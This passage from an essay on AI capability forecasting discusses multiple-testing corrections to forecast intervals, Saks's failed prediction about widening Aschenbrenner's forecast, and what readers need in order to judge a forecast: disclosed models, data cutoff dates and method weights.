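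The lower figure isn't necessarily better, because it relies on survey answers from a small community and the revised model assumes researchers solve the control problem in a single step. But the example shows that changing a model's structure can move an estimate that might otherwise look settled.

Publishing the final model doesn't reveal how many others its makers tried. *The Validation Crisis* (Saks, 2026), self-published by an engineer who builds trading systems, proposes widening a forecast's interval to account for the number of models tried, adapting a correction from finance. If a trader tests 200 worthless strategies with independent results, the best will on average look about 2.7 standard errors better than zero by luck. The trader should therefore require stronger evidence for the best one than for a strategy chosen in advance.

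Before doing the calculation, Saks predicted that his method would widen the interval of Leopold Aschenbrenner's well-known 2024 forecast by a factor of at least 2.3. The factor was 1.285, and he reports the failed prediction prominently. He concludes that his guess was wrong but the method is sound. The result does show that his guess was wrong, but finding out whether 1.285 is the right correction would require checking whether the widened intervals contain later outcomes about as often as they should.

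As Saks acknowledges, the method also relies on assumptions that fit AI poorly. The financial correction assumes that results are independent and come from a process that doesn't change, while AI progress is a trend whose causes have changed. Forecasters rarely disclose how many versions they tried, and capability forecasts have no standard measure of performance to correct. Saks marks results that rest on untested assumptions as provisional.

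Saks argues that Davidson's model is open to a multiple-testing criticism because its roughly 70 named parameters allow so many combinations. But having 70 parameters isn't the same as trying 70 models and keeping the best. A correction based on disclosed choices would also discourage disclosure, because it would penalise the forecasters who disclose most.

Widening a model's interval doesn't necessarily make it cover other models' forecasts. Making the straight line's interval for the 125-year horizon 1.285 times as wide, around the same mean, gives January 2031 to January 2034. The quadratic's mean of December 2029 is still more than a year before the interval begins. Readers learn more from the quadratic's result than from a wider interval around the straight line's.

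### What a reader needs in order to judge a forecast

Readers can first check for a list of the models the forecaster tried, including those left out of the result. The METR reanalysis reports the curve that reaches an infinite horizon at a finite date, even though the data provide no evidence about that date. It also discloses that an important candidate, a line with a bend, was left out of the fits to the longer record because the programs take so long to run.

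The date when a forecast's data end matters as much as its publication date. Halstead noted in August 2026 that some of the input data for that month's forecast had not been updated since December, and that he had since become more optimistic about AI companies' investment. Readers who want to score the forecast need to know which results he had already seen.

If a forecaster publishes each model's results, readers can replace the forecaster's weights with their own. In the two-curve example, equal weights put the mean date for a 125-year horizon around April 2031. A reader who gives the straight line 80% of the weight can calculate a mean of about January 2032 without running any code.

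Finally, readers need to know how much weight each method was given and why, so they can tell which weights new evidence should change. The AI Futures Project gave coding uplift the most weight partly because it is clearer what uplift an automated coder would bring. Evidence that companies can't reliably measure their current uplift would weaken the case for that method, while evidence about how time horizons grow would affect a different method.
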